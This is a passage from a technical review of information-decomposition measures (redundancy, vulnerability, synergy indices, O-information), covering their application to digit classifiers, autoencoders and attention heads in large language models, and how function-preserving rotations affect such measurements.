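With three or more sources, the averages can vary independently, as the secret-sharing system shows. That system's information is synergistic because no single source reveals it, but it is also robust because it survives the loss of any one source. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "redundant" and two of "synergistic". Information that two or more sources each reveal on their own is always robust, but robust information need not be readable from a single source. Information that depends critically on two or more sources can never be read from a single source, but the converse is false.

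The two averages still constrain each other, since r̄ + v̄ cannot exceed n. If the sources are arranged in a circle, each source i can be paired with the next source, j. Source i carries no more information about Y than all the sources except j carry together. Adding the information that j contributes beyond those sources gives the total, I(X;Y), so each of the n pairs contributes at most I(X;Y) to the combined numerators. High redundancy therefore limits vulnerability, but vulnerability is not determined when redundancy is low.

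The dual of an atom lists every set formed by picking one source from each of the atom's collections, except sets that contain a smaller one. The dual of 1·2·3 is 123, the dual of 1·23 is 12·13, and taking the dual twice restores the original atom. Gutknecht and colleagues prove that taking the dual always exchanges r and v. In ordinary language, however, r = 1 and v = 1 are not comparable thresholds, because a file on one disk is not redundant, but a house that depends on a single screw is already vulnerable.

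### An error-correcting code under increasing noise

The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to four data bits so that a receiver can correct any single flipped bit. Each check bit is the exclusive-or of three data bits. Gutknecht and colleagues treat the seven received bits as sources and one of the original data bits as the target. All messages are equally likely, and the channel flips each transmitted bit independently with a fixed probability. The system is small enough to calculate the following values exactly.

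| Probability of a flip | Total information | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 bits | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 bits | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 bits | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 bits | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 bits | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Approaching 0.5 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 |

Without noise, the data bit arrives intact in its own position, and no other single position gives any information about it, so r̄ = 1. If that position is lost, the other six determine the bit through the checks, so v̄ = 0.

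A little noise makes the bit's own position less reliable. The other positions help correct it, but only in combination, so r̄ falls below 1. v̄ rises because losing any position now leaves fewer bits for correcting errors. At a flip probability of 0.2, v̄ is above 1, which indicates that some of the information depends on more than one position.

Under heavy noise both averages return towards 1. Reconstructing the data bit from a check requires at least three other received bits, any of which may be wrong, so the reconstruction becomes useless sooner than the single received copy does. The little information that remains is almost entirely unique to the bit's own position. The two averages together are more informative than either alone. For example, r̄ is about 0.80 at flip probabilities of both 0.05 and 0.2, but v̄ is twice as large at 0.2.

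### The redundancy-synergy index and its dual

Neuroscientists had used a close relative of r̄ for more than two decades. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, developed measures of redundancy for groups of neurons that respond to sounds. Their work is the origin of the redundancy-synergy index (RSI), which compares what the sources carry separately with what they carry together:

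RSI = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y).

Positive values suggest redundancy and negative values synergy. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) and *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which applies the index to passages of text. Comparing published values therefore requires checking each paper's definition.

With two sources, the RSI equals redundancy minus synergy. With more, its meaning was less clear. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, showed that for three sources the index counts information shared by all three twice and information shared by only two once. The average degree of redundancy turns this observation into a general formula:

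RSI = (r̄ − 1) I(X;Y).

The index weights each atom by r − 1. Synergistic information (r = 0) has weight −1, information readable from exactly one source has weight 0, and information readable from k sources has weight k − 1. The index is positive exactly when r̄ is above 1. It balances redundancy against synergy unevenly, because it weights redundancy by the number of sources but weights all synergy equally.

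The main practical difference is that the RSI is an amount in bits and r̄ is a proportion. Two layers can have the same r̄ but different RSIs if one carries more information. Chechik (2006) discusses a similar problem in comparisons between brain areas. Single neurons carried more information in some areas than in others, which set different limits on the redundancy of pairs. The measure therefore needed normalising, because otherwise the difference between the areas looked larger. A proportion alone hides the size of the effect, so it makes sense to report the total information alongside r̄.

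The RSI also has an interpretation that requires no information atoms. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar, 2024) compares two families of models. In the first, the sources are independent of each other once the target is known, as when each is a separate noisy copy of it. In the second, the sources are independent when the target is not known, and the target depends on them jointly, as in an exclusive-or. The log-likelihood ratio per sample between the best models of the two families converges to the RSI as the number of samples grows. A positive value means the first family fits the data better.

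By analogy, Gutknecht and colleagues defined a dual redundancy-synergy index (DRSI):

DRSI = (1 − v̄) I(X;Y) = I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xⱼ;Y | all other sources).

The DRSI gives robust information a weight of 1 and information that depends on k sources a weight of −(k − 1), so information that depends on exactly one source drops out. In the secret-sharing system, the RSI is −1.58 bits and the DRSI is +1.58 bits. The system is therefore mainly synergistic if one cares about reading single sources, and mainly redundant if one cares about losing them.

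### How O-information differs

O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced as a summary of a whole system, also balances redundancy against synergy without individual atoms. For n variables it is

Ω(X) = (n − 2) H(X) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all variables except Xⱼ)].

For n binary variables, O-information ranges from n − 2, when all of them are copies of one fair coin, to 2 − n, when one is the exclusive-or of the others and the others are independent fair coins. It is always zero for two variables. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that it is invariant under invertible transformations of individual variables. The same is true of r̄ and v̄.

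Unlike r̄ and v̄, O-information has no target and treats all variables alike. This suits a system such as a group of interacting spins but can mislead when the question is about a label. For example, suppose three neurons all copy one coin flip that is independent of the label, and a fourth neuron copies the label. O-information adds up over independent parts. The three copies contribute 1 bit, and the fourth neuron and the label contribute nothing because O-information is zero for any pair. The total is positive, which indicates redundancy, although only one neuron carries information about the label. The averages r̄ and v̄ are both 1, as they should be when a single neuron carries all of that information.

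The measures coincide in the smallest case, since for two sources and a target the O-information of the three variables equals the RSI. For larger systems, Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar proved that

RSI = Ω(X,Y) − Ω(X|Y),

where the last term is the O-information that remains among the sources when the target is known. Similar algebra gives

DRSI = Ω(X,Y) − Ω(X).

The dual index is therefore the amount by which O-information changes when the target joins the sources.

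### Redundancy and synergy can cancel

An O-information near zero can mean either that the interactions are weak or that strong redundancy and synergy cancel (*Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies*, 2026). The averages r̄ and v̄ are ambiguous in the same way.

Gutknecht and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. Let X₁, X₂ and Z be independent fair coins, let X₃ and X₄ both be copies of Z, and let the target have two parts, Y = (X₁ xor X₂, Z). The first part is purely synergistic and the second purely redundant. X₁ and X₂ each carry no information about the target on their own, while X₃ and X₄ each carry one bit. Given all the other sources, X₁ and X₂ each add one bit, and X₃ and X₄ add nothing. The individual contributions sum to 2 bits, as do the conditional ones, and the sources together carry 2 bits about the target, so (r̄, v̄)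 = (1, 1). A purely unique encoding has the same values, although no information in this system is unique to one source. The O-information of the five variables is zero.

They reply that the averages are summaries and cannot replace a full decomposition. When there is a theoretical reason to group the sources, one can compute the averages for subsets of them. The pair X₁ and X₂ gives (0, 2), and the pair X₃ and X₄ gives (2, 0), which reveals both kinds of encoding. Testing every subset would lose the linear scaling, though it would still take less work than a full decomposition.

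This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it works only when different sources carry the redundant and synergistic information. In an example by Griffith and Koch, the same two sources carry both kinds. Let A, B and C be independent fair coins, with X₁ = (A, C), X₂ = (B, C) and Y = (A xor B, C). Each source determines C, but only both together determine A xor B. The averages are again (1, 1). The only smaller subsets are single sources, and a single informative source always gives (1, 1).

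Splitting the target instead of the sources avoids this problem. Gutknecht and colleagues show that the averages remain Shannon observables when every term is conditioned on another variable, so we can compute them first for C, which gives (2, 0), and then for the exclusive-or given C, which gives (0, 2). By the chain rule of mutual information, the overall values are the average of these two results, weighted by the information in each part. This is not guaranteed for individual atoms, because the target chain rule conflicts with non-negativity and re-encoding invariance, as Matthias and colleagues proved. The split also has to be meaningful. For a set of digits, one might ask first whether a digit is odd or even and then which digit it is, but other divisions would be equally valid and could reveal different structure.

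r̄ and v̄ cannot distinguish some systems that differ. The two systems of James and Crutchfield have the same entropies for every group of variables, so r̄ and v̄ are 1 in both, as are the averages for every subset of the sources.

### When there is almost no information

Both averages have I(X;Y) in the denominator, so they are undefined when the sources carry no information about the target. No single value would fit there, because the limit as I(X;Y) approaches zero depends on how the information is lost. Suppose the target is a fair coin and three sources are noisy copies of it. If the noise flips all three copies together, they remain identical, so r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0 at every noise level short of complete randomness. If it flips each copy independently, the copies become less redundant as the noise increases, and both averages approach 1.

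Estimation errors make this worse. Five independent binary units that are unrelated to a binary label have no mutual information with it, but in a large sample the usual estimate from counts is slightly above zero. The average error is proportional to the number of possible states minus one, which is 1 for a single unit, 15 for four units and 31 for all five. The ratios of these average errors are 5/31, or 0.16, for r̄ and 5 × (31 − 15)/31, or 2.6, for v̄, so pure noise would look like a highly synergistic and vulnerable code.

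The RSI and DRSI don't have this singularity, because they multiply the ratios by the total information and so go to zero when it does. Gutknecht and colleagues recommend the RSI as an effect size for the same reason. A value of r̄ or v̄ is hard to interpret without the total information and an estimate of its error.

### What a value below 1 implies

Calculating r̄ requires no assumption about the sign of the atoms, but interpreting it often requires assuming that none is negative. Under that assumption, the share of information that no single source reveals is at least 1 − r̄, so there is some synergy if r̄ is below 1, and most of the information is synergistic if r̄ is below 0.5. Similarly, the share of robust information is at least 1 − v̄.

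These guarantees fail when some atoms are negative. The exclusive-or of two coins has r̄ = 0 under every PID, so the bound requires all of its one bit to be synergistic. But the shared-exclusions rule, with its negative redundancy, leaves only 0.415 bits of synergy. Other published rules also produce negative values. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several on one distribution and finds negative redundancy under Finn and Lizier's rule. Gutknecht and colleagues state the assumption of non-negative atoms wherever they draw such conclusions. A claim that r̄ below 1 demonstrates synergy in a network needs the same assumption. Without it, r̄ below 1 shows only that the single-source terms add up to less than the total.

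Values above 1 are harder to interpret even with non-negative atoms, because they can come from a lot of information shared by a few sources or a little information shared by many. At least (r̄ − 1)/(n − 1) of the information is redundant. For r̄ = 2, this minimum is 25% with five sources but 1% with 101. An r̄ above (n + 1)/2 guarantees that most of the information is redundant. The same formulas relate v̄ to the share of information that depends on two or more sources. Comparing the averages between layers of different widths is therefore risky.

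Vulnerability also has a meaning that does not depend on atoms. Replacing source j with a constant, or with random values unrelated to everything else, raises the remaining uncertainty about the target by exactly I(Xⱼ;Y | all other sources), and no later processing can undo the loss. Engineers think of redundancy as tolerance to faults, and *Measuring the Redundancy of Information from a Source Failure Perspective* (Milzman, 2024) defines a redundancy measure on that basis.

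From this, Gutknecht and colleagues derive the minimum rise in a decoder's average log loss when it loses a source. If the decoder assigns probabilities to the labels and already extracts all the information in the sources, the rise is at least the information lost. Refitting the decoder optimally after removing the source achieves this minimum exactly. The minimum rises from removing each source in turn add up to v̄ I(X;Y), so v̄ measures their total relative to the information available at the start.

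The corresponding bound for classification errors is weaker. With ten possible labels, losing half a bit forces an error rate of about 6% or more, even if the sources originally determined the label. Small losses give bounds close to zero, so the result tells us little about highly redundant codes. Both bounds apply to the best possible decoder. The later layers of a trained network may do much worse, because they keep their old weights after a unit is lost.

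## Redundancy, vulnerability and synergy measured in trained networks

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht and colleagues tested how badly losing a unit affects a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. They also tracked the network's average degrees of redundancy (r̄) and vulnerability (v̄) during training.

### A digit classifier with three narrow layers

The network has five hidden layers of tanh units. Three have five neurons each, so differences in width cannot distort comparisons between them. While the network runs, it rounds each activation to one of eight evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1. The level is picked at random from the two nearest, with the nearer one more likely. Gutknecht and colleagues analysed ten copies of the network, each trained from different random weights for 10,000 epochs on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The copies reached 99.9% accuracy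 on those images and 95.5% on 60,000 test images.

The neurons of a layer are the sources and the correct digit is the target. Gutknecht and colleagues compute the information terms from the training images alone, treating them as the whole population. This avoids generalising from a sample of images, but the results describe how the network encodes digits it was trained on.

In all three narrow layers, r̄ rose sharply during the first epoch. It then levelled off in the first layer, while in the two deeper layers it dipped and later rose again. By the end, r̄ was lower in the first layer than in either deeper layer in every run, but the order of the two deeper layers varied. In every layer and every run, v̄ fell during training, and it was highest in the first layer. The digit therefore became readable from more single neurons, and reading it depended less on any particular neuron.

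A changing total cannot explain the later part of these trends. To recover 99.9% of the labels, the network must keep all but about 0.02 of the 3.3 bits in a digit's label, so the total, which is the denominator of both averages, hardly changes.

The number of levels is a bigger worry. With infinitely fine levels, a tanh unit would give almost every image its own activation. The label could then be read from any single neuron, so r̄ would be 5 and v̄ would be 0 whether or not the network had learned anything. Gutknecht and colleagues repeated the training and analysis with six and ten levels, ten runs each, and found the same main trends. This is reassuring about the choice of eight levels, but the range is narrow, and the direction of the trends is better supported than any particular value.

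### Silencing one neuron at a time

Each neuron contributes its own share to v̄:

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ;Y | all other neurons) / I(X;Y).

To see whether this share matters in practice, Gutknecht and colleagues took all 150 neurons in the narrow layers of the ten networks, fixed each one's activation at zero in turn, and recorded the drop in test accuracy. The average drop was between 2.8% and 16.9%, depending on the layer. Silencing neurons with a higher vᵢ tended to lower accuracy more, with rank correlations of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers and 0.72 overall.

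Fano's inequality gives part of the reason. Suppose a decoder guesses the digit and is wrong with probability p. To learn the true digit, someone who has seen the guess needs to know whether it was right, which takes at most h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. If it was wrong, they must also find out which of the other nine digits is correct, which takes at most log₂ 9 bits. Therefore

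H(Y | guess) ≤ h(p) + p log₂ 9.

Silencing neuron i leaves at least vᵢ I(X;Y) bits of uncertainty about the digit, so the error rate p must be large enough to make the right-hand side at least vᵢ I(X;Y). For example, silencing a neuron with vᵢ = 0.05 removes 0.17 bits of information about the digit, so the error rate must be at least 1.6%.

The real damage can be much greater, because the later layers keep their old weights. Gutknecht and colleagues split the rise in log loss exactly into the information lost, vᵢ I(X;Y), and the increase in the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the best possible ones. Only the first part follows from vᵢ. The bound alone would guarantee an error rate of 16.9% only if removing a neuron lost 1.2 bits, over a third of the label information. The bound doesn't guarantee that vᵢ correlates with damage, so the correlation is an empirical finding.

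Silencing a neuron by setting it to zero also sends the next layer a value that never occurred in training, since the nearest of the eight levels are −1/7 and 1/7. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input. Because neurons in the same network are not independent, the reported p-value (below 10⁻²⁴ for the pooled correlation) overstates the certainty.

Gutknecht and colleagues compared vᵢ with five standard scores of a neuron's importance. One of them, Taylor saliency, uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed.

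| Score | First narrow layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, vᵢ | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Taylor saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vᵢ has a significant correlation with the damage in every layer, but the measures it was compared with were weak. Saliency may have performed poorly because the loss on the training images was already close to zero, which leaves small gradients. The comparison also omits each neuron's own mutual information with the label, and the damage that silencing the neuron causes on training images. That damage is easy to measure and would probably predict the damage on test images better than vᵢ does. The experiment is good evidence that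 vᵢ is meaningful, but weaker evidence that it is needed to find important neurons.

### Training a layer to do without any one neuron

A further experiment dropped a randomly chosen neuron from one of the narrow layers in every forward pass of training. This "one-neuron dropout" cut the layer's v̄ about a hundredfold and left accuracy essentially unchanged. Silencing a neuron after training reduced test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average.

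The training nearly required this result. If a network classifies its training images almost perfectly with any one neuron missing, the other four must hold nearly all the label information, so v̄ must be near zero. Silencing a neuron is also the same operation as the dropout, so the later layers had already been trained to handle it. The experiment is best seen as a positive control, in which Gutknecht and colleagues built in a known property and v̄ detected it.

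Less predictably, r̄ rose only moderately, and only in the first narrow layer. The dropout networks thus became far more robust without a matching increase in the number of single neurons that reveal the label. This supports treating redundancy and vulnerability as separate quantities.

### A face autoencoder, and what width alone produces

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. Gutknecht and colleagues trained one on 100,000 small photographs of faces, again with eight activation levels and ten runs per setting. It had three convolutional layers on each side of a bottleneck of 12, 16, 20 or 128 units. The target was the input image. The largest layers had 2,048 sources, far too many for a full decomposition.

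With 128 bottleneck units, r̄ rose quickly in every layer except the first and then stayed roughly constant. Decoder layers, which come after the bottleneck, had a higher r̄ than encoder layers of the same size. v̄ was zero up to numerical error in every layer. Among the three smaller bottlenecks, wider ones had a higher r̄ and a lower v̄.

These values look impressive until one considers the target. Naming one of 100,000 equally likely images takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so that is all the information that 2,048 neurons can have about it. Once a layer identifies the image,

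r̄ = (number of neurons) × (average information per neuron) / 16.6,

which grows with width. v̄ is practically zero as soon as the layer can identify the image without any one of its neurons.

The strength of this effect is clear in a code that computes nothing, such as one that assigns each image a random pattern of zeros and ones across n binary units. Each unit carries about one bit of information about the image, and the averages depend only on n.

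| Random binary units | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 0.0000002 |
| 2,048 | 123 | 0 to hundreds of decimal places |

Learning is therefore not needed to explain the high redundancy and near-zero vulnerability in the wide layers, or much of the bottleneck result. In the random code, each additional unit roughly halves v̄ once the images are mostly distinguishable, so eight more units divide it by a few hundred. In the trained networks, v̄ differed by a factor of roughly 100 between bottlenecks of 12 and 20 units.

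Width cannot explain the difference between encoder and decoder layers of equal size. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that decoder layers have less information about the input to represent, because the bottleneck discards some of it, and that this leaves more room for redundancy. This explanation is doubtful for the network with 128 bottleneck units, which could easily keep all 16.6 bits. If it does, the higher r̄ means only that single decoder neurons distinguish the training images better than encoder neurons do. About 3 of the 16.6 bits only specify which flipped or rotated version of a photograph the network received, since the dataset contains up to ten versions of each.

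The autoencoder shows that the averages can be computed at this scale, but they would be more informative about what the network has learned with a target that takes few values, such as the person's identity or the direction of the light.

### How many neurons must be read together

The digit classifiers came from an earlier project by Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. They asked how many neurons one needs to read together, on average, to obtain a piece of label information. For each information atom, they took the size of the smallest set of neurons that gives access to it. The "representational complexity", C, is the average of these sizes, weighted by the information in each atom. C is 1 if each piece of information can be read from some single neuron, and equals the number of neurons in the layer if every piece requires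 reading the whole layer.

Unlike r̄ and v̄, C depends on the rule used for partial information decomposition. When the target is a copy of two independent coin flips, C is 1.21 under the shared-exclusions rule, which Ehrlich and colleagues use, 1 under BROJA, and 1.5 under the minimum-mutual-information rule (MMI). Ehrlich and colleagues consider shared exclusions the most natural choice for neural networks because it draws only on probability theory, but they do not test whether their results hold under other rules.

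In 20 runs on MNIST, the complexity C fell during training and was lower in each successive five-neuron layer. It also fell in the last layers of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, ending close to 1. When the network had to output the digit in a binary code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers still ended below 1.46, so the output format did not determine their final value.

Two other measures declined overall during training, but neither fell consistently from layer to layer. One was an information measure by Kyle Reing and colleagues that avoids atoms, and the other was the local intrinsic dimension of the activations, which ignores the label. Ehrlich and colleagues take C's consistent ordering of the layers as a point in its favour, but this is a weak argument because nobody knows independently that later layers must be simpler.

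They also trained networks on MNIST images with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. C peaked at around epoch 200, when training accuracy was rising. It then fell on the training images but stayed high on test images, which also had random labels. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that such a gap might help researchers understand overfitting. However, nothing a network learns in training can help it predict random labels on new images, so any information measured there is accidental. Accidental information tends to look synergistic, so estimation error alone would probably produce a high C on the test images.

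*Shannon observables* identifies another limitation of C, which is 1 whether only one neuron reveals the label by itself or all five do. Losing a neuron could be disastrous in the first case but harmless in the second. The rise in r̄ and fall in v̄ indicate that the digit classifiers moved toward the second case. In turn, r̄ misses a distinction that C captures, between information that needs two neurons and information that needs five. The two studies agree, but this is not a replication because Gutknecht and colleagues reused classifiers from the earlier work.

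For layers with more than five neurons, Ehrlich and colleagues tried sampling five at random, but showed that this can overestimate or underestimate C. Information that looks synergistic within the sample may be available from a neuron outside it, and synergy among more than five neurons cannot be detected. Merging neurons into groups of d is safer, because the true C then lies between the grouped value and d times that value. They also warned against studying neurons only in pairs, because high values of C early in training suggest that larger groups matter.

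### A "synergistic core" in language models

Despite this warning, the best-known result on synergy in large language models is based on pairs. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues adapted a method from neuroscience in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). A study of brain scans, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), had associated redundancy with sensory and motor processing, and synergy with complex cognition.

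The method treats each attention head like a brain region. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, with tasks ranging from correcting grammar to writing stories. At each token, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length (norm) of each head's output vector. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two norms at one token carry about the same two norms at the next.

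This extension of PID, called integrated information decomposition or ΦID, applies the four categories to both the present and the future, which makes 16 atoms. In the paper, "synergy" means information that is synergistic at both times, and "redundancy" means information that is redundant at both. A head's synergy and redundancy are averages over all the pairs that include it. The heads are then ranked by each quantity, and the difference between a head's two ranks shows whether it is relatively synergistic or relatively redundant.

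In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, attention heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while those in early and late layers were more redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the analysis used its experts, subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens, instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training checkpoints, the middle-layer peak in synergy was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

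Three interventions tested whether the core matters.

- **Removal.** Switching off heads or experts in order of their rank, most synergistic first, changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order.
- **Noise.** Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of units reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random units. Noise in the most redundant units did the least harm.
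- **Fine-tuning.** In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning restricted to the more synergistic half of the heads gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half or the more redundant half. The differences were about 1.4 and 5.0 standard deviations between runs. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions showed no significant difference.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues link the last result to earlier evidence that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorisation. Their result comes from one small model with five runs per condition. For each run, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmark.

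A more serious problem with all three interventions is that the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the comparisons also contrast middle layers with early and late ones, or with a mixture of all layers. If middle layers matter more for mathematics for whatever reason, any label that mainly selects heads in those layers would give similar results. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position.

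### Pairs, norms, ranks and the redundancy rule

Each simplification in the method loses information. The norm measures how strongly a head writes to the rest of the model but not what it writes, so two outputs of equal length and opposite meaning count as the same, a limitation Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Ranking the heads hides how much they differ, because some heads must come first even if all have almost the same synergy. The plots also rescale each model's profile to run from 0 to 1, which makes a small peak look as tall as a large one.

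Measuring only pairs of units can miss synergy among larger groups. If the target is the exclusive-or of three independent coins, no pair carries any information about it. A pair can also look synergistic even though a third unit holds the same information alone. Gutknecht and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work by Alexandra Proca and colleagues, who linked the damage from losing a neuron to its average pairwise synergy. Unlike vulnerability, that average doesn't take the rest of the layer into account, so it can be high even when the other neurons preserve everything the neuron contributes.

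The redundancy rule causes the most serious difficulty. The paper's methods section names Williams and Beer's original rule, but Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI, even though Rosas is an author of both papers. *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the MMI version of the ΦID formula, which takes the smallest relevant mutual information as the shared amount.

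This formula can count synergy even between two switches that never interact. Suppose each switch's position is set by an independent fair coin flip and then stays fixed. The present positions carry 2 bits about the next ones, one bit for each switch. Each switch alone carries 1 bit about the future pair, so the formula counts 1 bit as shared, even though the bits concern different switches. Solving for the 16 atoms then gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative atoms keeping the total at 2 bits. Williams and Beer's rule also counts the bit as shared.

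Two heads can therefore score as highly synergistic without integrating any information, because each one's norm is predictable from its own past and unrelated to the other's. Middle-layer heads might behave this way, while the norms of heads in early and late layers might rise and fall together with the type of token. It is unknown whether this explains the observed peak. Pairing one head's norms with another head's norms from a different response would help to answer this, because it preserves each head's pattern over time but removes any interaction between them.

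Zhang and colleagues found the middle-layer pattern again in Qwen3 and Gemma3 on school mathematics problems. They used the same norms and pairs, so their study is better evidence that the pattern is reproducible than that its interpretation is correct. The two kinds of head separated clearly on the harder part of a set of science questions (ARC Challenge) but were mixed on the easier part. They call this a phase transition, which two levels of difficulty cannot establish. If the core depends on task difficulty, it is puzzling that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found it with prompts as easy as "Why do people wear sunglasses?"

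*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies a different measure to groups of three heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, and finds them redundant. This agrees with a redundant early layer but gives no evidence about the middle layers. The numbers also need checking, because one set of pairwise values is nearly constant at 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and may be just the highest value that an estimate from 500 samples can reach.

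### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this criterion to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

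One of their tests starts from a summary V of the whole system, such as the total error of a group of agents. It compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later).

A positive Ψ indicates synergy, assuming non-negative atoms. Since V is computed from the parts, Ψ can be positive only if r̄ is below 1 when the parts are the sources and the later V is the target. The test therefore doesn't require a redundancy rule. A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum subtracts shared information once for every part that has it.

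The case for a common criterion is strong because "more than the sum of its parts" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the parts, the outcome and the sum. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not supply the parts, the outcome, the timescale or the redundancy rule. They ask researchers to justify these choices, try a second redundancy rule that could disagree with the first, compare the result with shuffled data, and use interventions before making causal claims.

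Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues meet part of this standard because they studied both heads and experts and intervened on the models. But they report neither a second rule nor a comparison with shuffled series, and their target is the future norms of the same two heads rather than a task outcome. By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, the decomposition alone does not show that the models' mathematical ability is emergent, although the paper presents the core as one of its main examples.

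The criterion may also be too easy to satisfy. A single unit that computes the logical AND of two independent coin flips has r̄ = 0.77, so it carries synergistic information under every non-negative decomposition, yet few people would call its behaviour emergent. The amount of synergy, and how it compares with the amount in simpler systems, matters more than whether it exceeds zero.

Riedl and Rosas expect increasingly capable systems to move from redundancy to synergy when resources are limited. They conjecture, for example, that this happens in "grokking", when a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. The digit classifiers moved in the opposite direction, with rising r̄ and falling C. This is compatible with their expectation because the digit studies measure information about a label, while the language-model studies measure information about the heads' own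 future activity. The two kinds of information could change in opposite directions during a single training run.

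## Changes of coordinates that leave the network's function unchanged

Every measurement of redundancy or synergy inside a network requires choosing sources, such as the neurons in a layer or the attention heads in a language model. But networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function with different intermediate activations, and measurements on those activations may then differ.

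### Reordering, rescaling and rotating

The simplest change that preserves the network's function is to reorder a layer's units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This reordering does not change the average degree of redundancy (r̄) or the average degree of vulnerability (v̄), because both are sums over all the sources.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by any positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). This rescaling re-encodes each activation separately, so r̄ and v̄ again stay the same. A tanh unit allows only a change of sign, because tanh(cz) is proportional to tanh(z) only if c is 1 or −1.

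Transformers allow a much larger family of changes. The hidden state at each token position is a vector called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks (each with a hidden layer of neurons) read this vector through weight matrices and add their outputs back to it. No nonlinear function acts on individual coordinates of the stream, so one can rotate everything the model writes to the stream and build the inverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it without changing the network's function.

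The only obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, so any rotation is allowed. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but one can first move the gains into the matrices that follow. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling, so it doesn't allow every rotation. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but subtracting their means gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −2.5), which have different lengths. With LayerNorm, a rotation must therefore leave the all-ones direction fixed. In a stream with d coordinates, that still allows every rotation of the other d − 1 dimensions.

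These rotations are used in model compression. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, mentions QuaRot and SpinQuant, which rotate the residual stream and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights. Two copies of a model can therefore have the same behaviour but different hidden coordinates.

### A criterion that r̄ and v̄ fail

Karasan derives a criterion from this freedom. Let X contain a layer's hidden states, with one row per token. If someone reads a statistic T as a property of the model's function, then

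T(XR) = T(X)

must hold for every rotation R that the architecture allows. A statistic that fails may still correctly describe the hidden states in one coordinate system.

Mixing two sources can change r̄ and v̄. If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, X₁ and X₂, then (r̄, v̄) = (0, 2). If we describe the same system with the sources X₁ xor X₂ and X₂, the first source equals Y and the second adds nothing, so the averages become (1, 1).

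A rotation can have an even larger effect than the exclusive-or, which is not a rotation. If we write the outcomes of the coins as −1 and 1 and rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₂ − X₁)/√2. The first coordinate is ±√2 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the second is 0 if they match and ±√2 if they differ, so either coordinate alone reveals Y.

| Sources | Each source alone | Each source, given the other | r̄ | v̄ |
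|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 and 0 bits | 1 and 1 bits | 0 | 2 |
| X₁ xor X₂, and X₂ | 1 and 0 bits | 1 and 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
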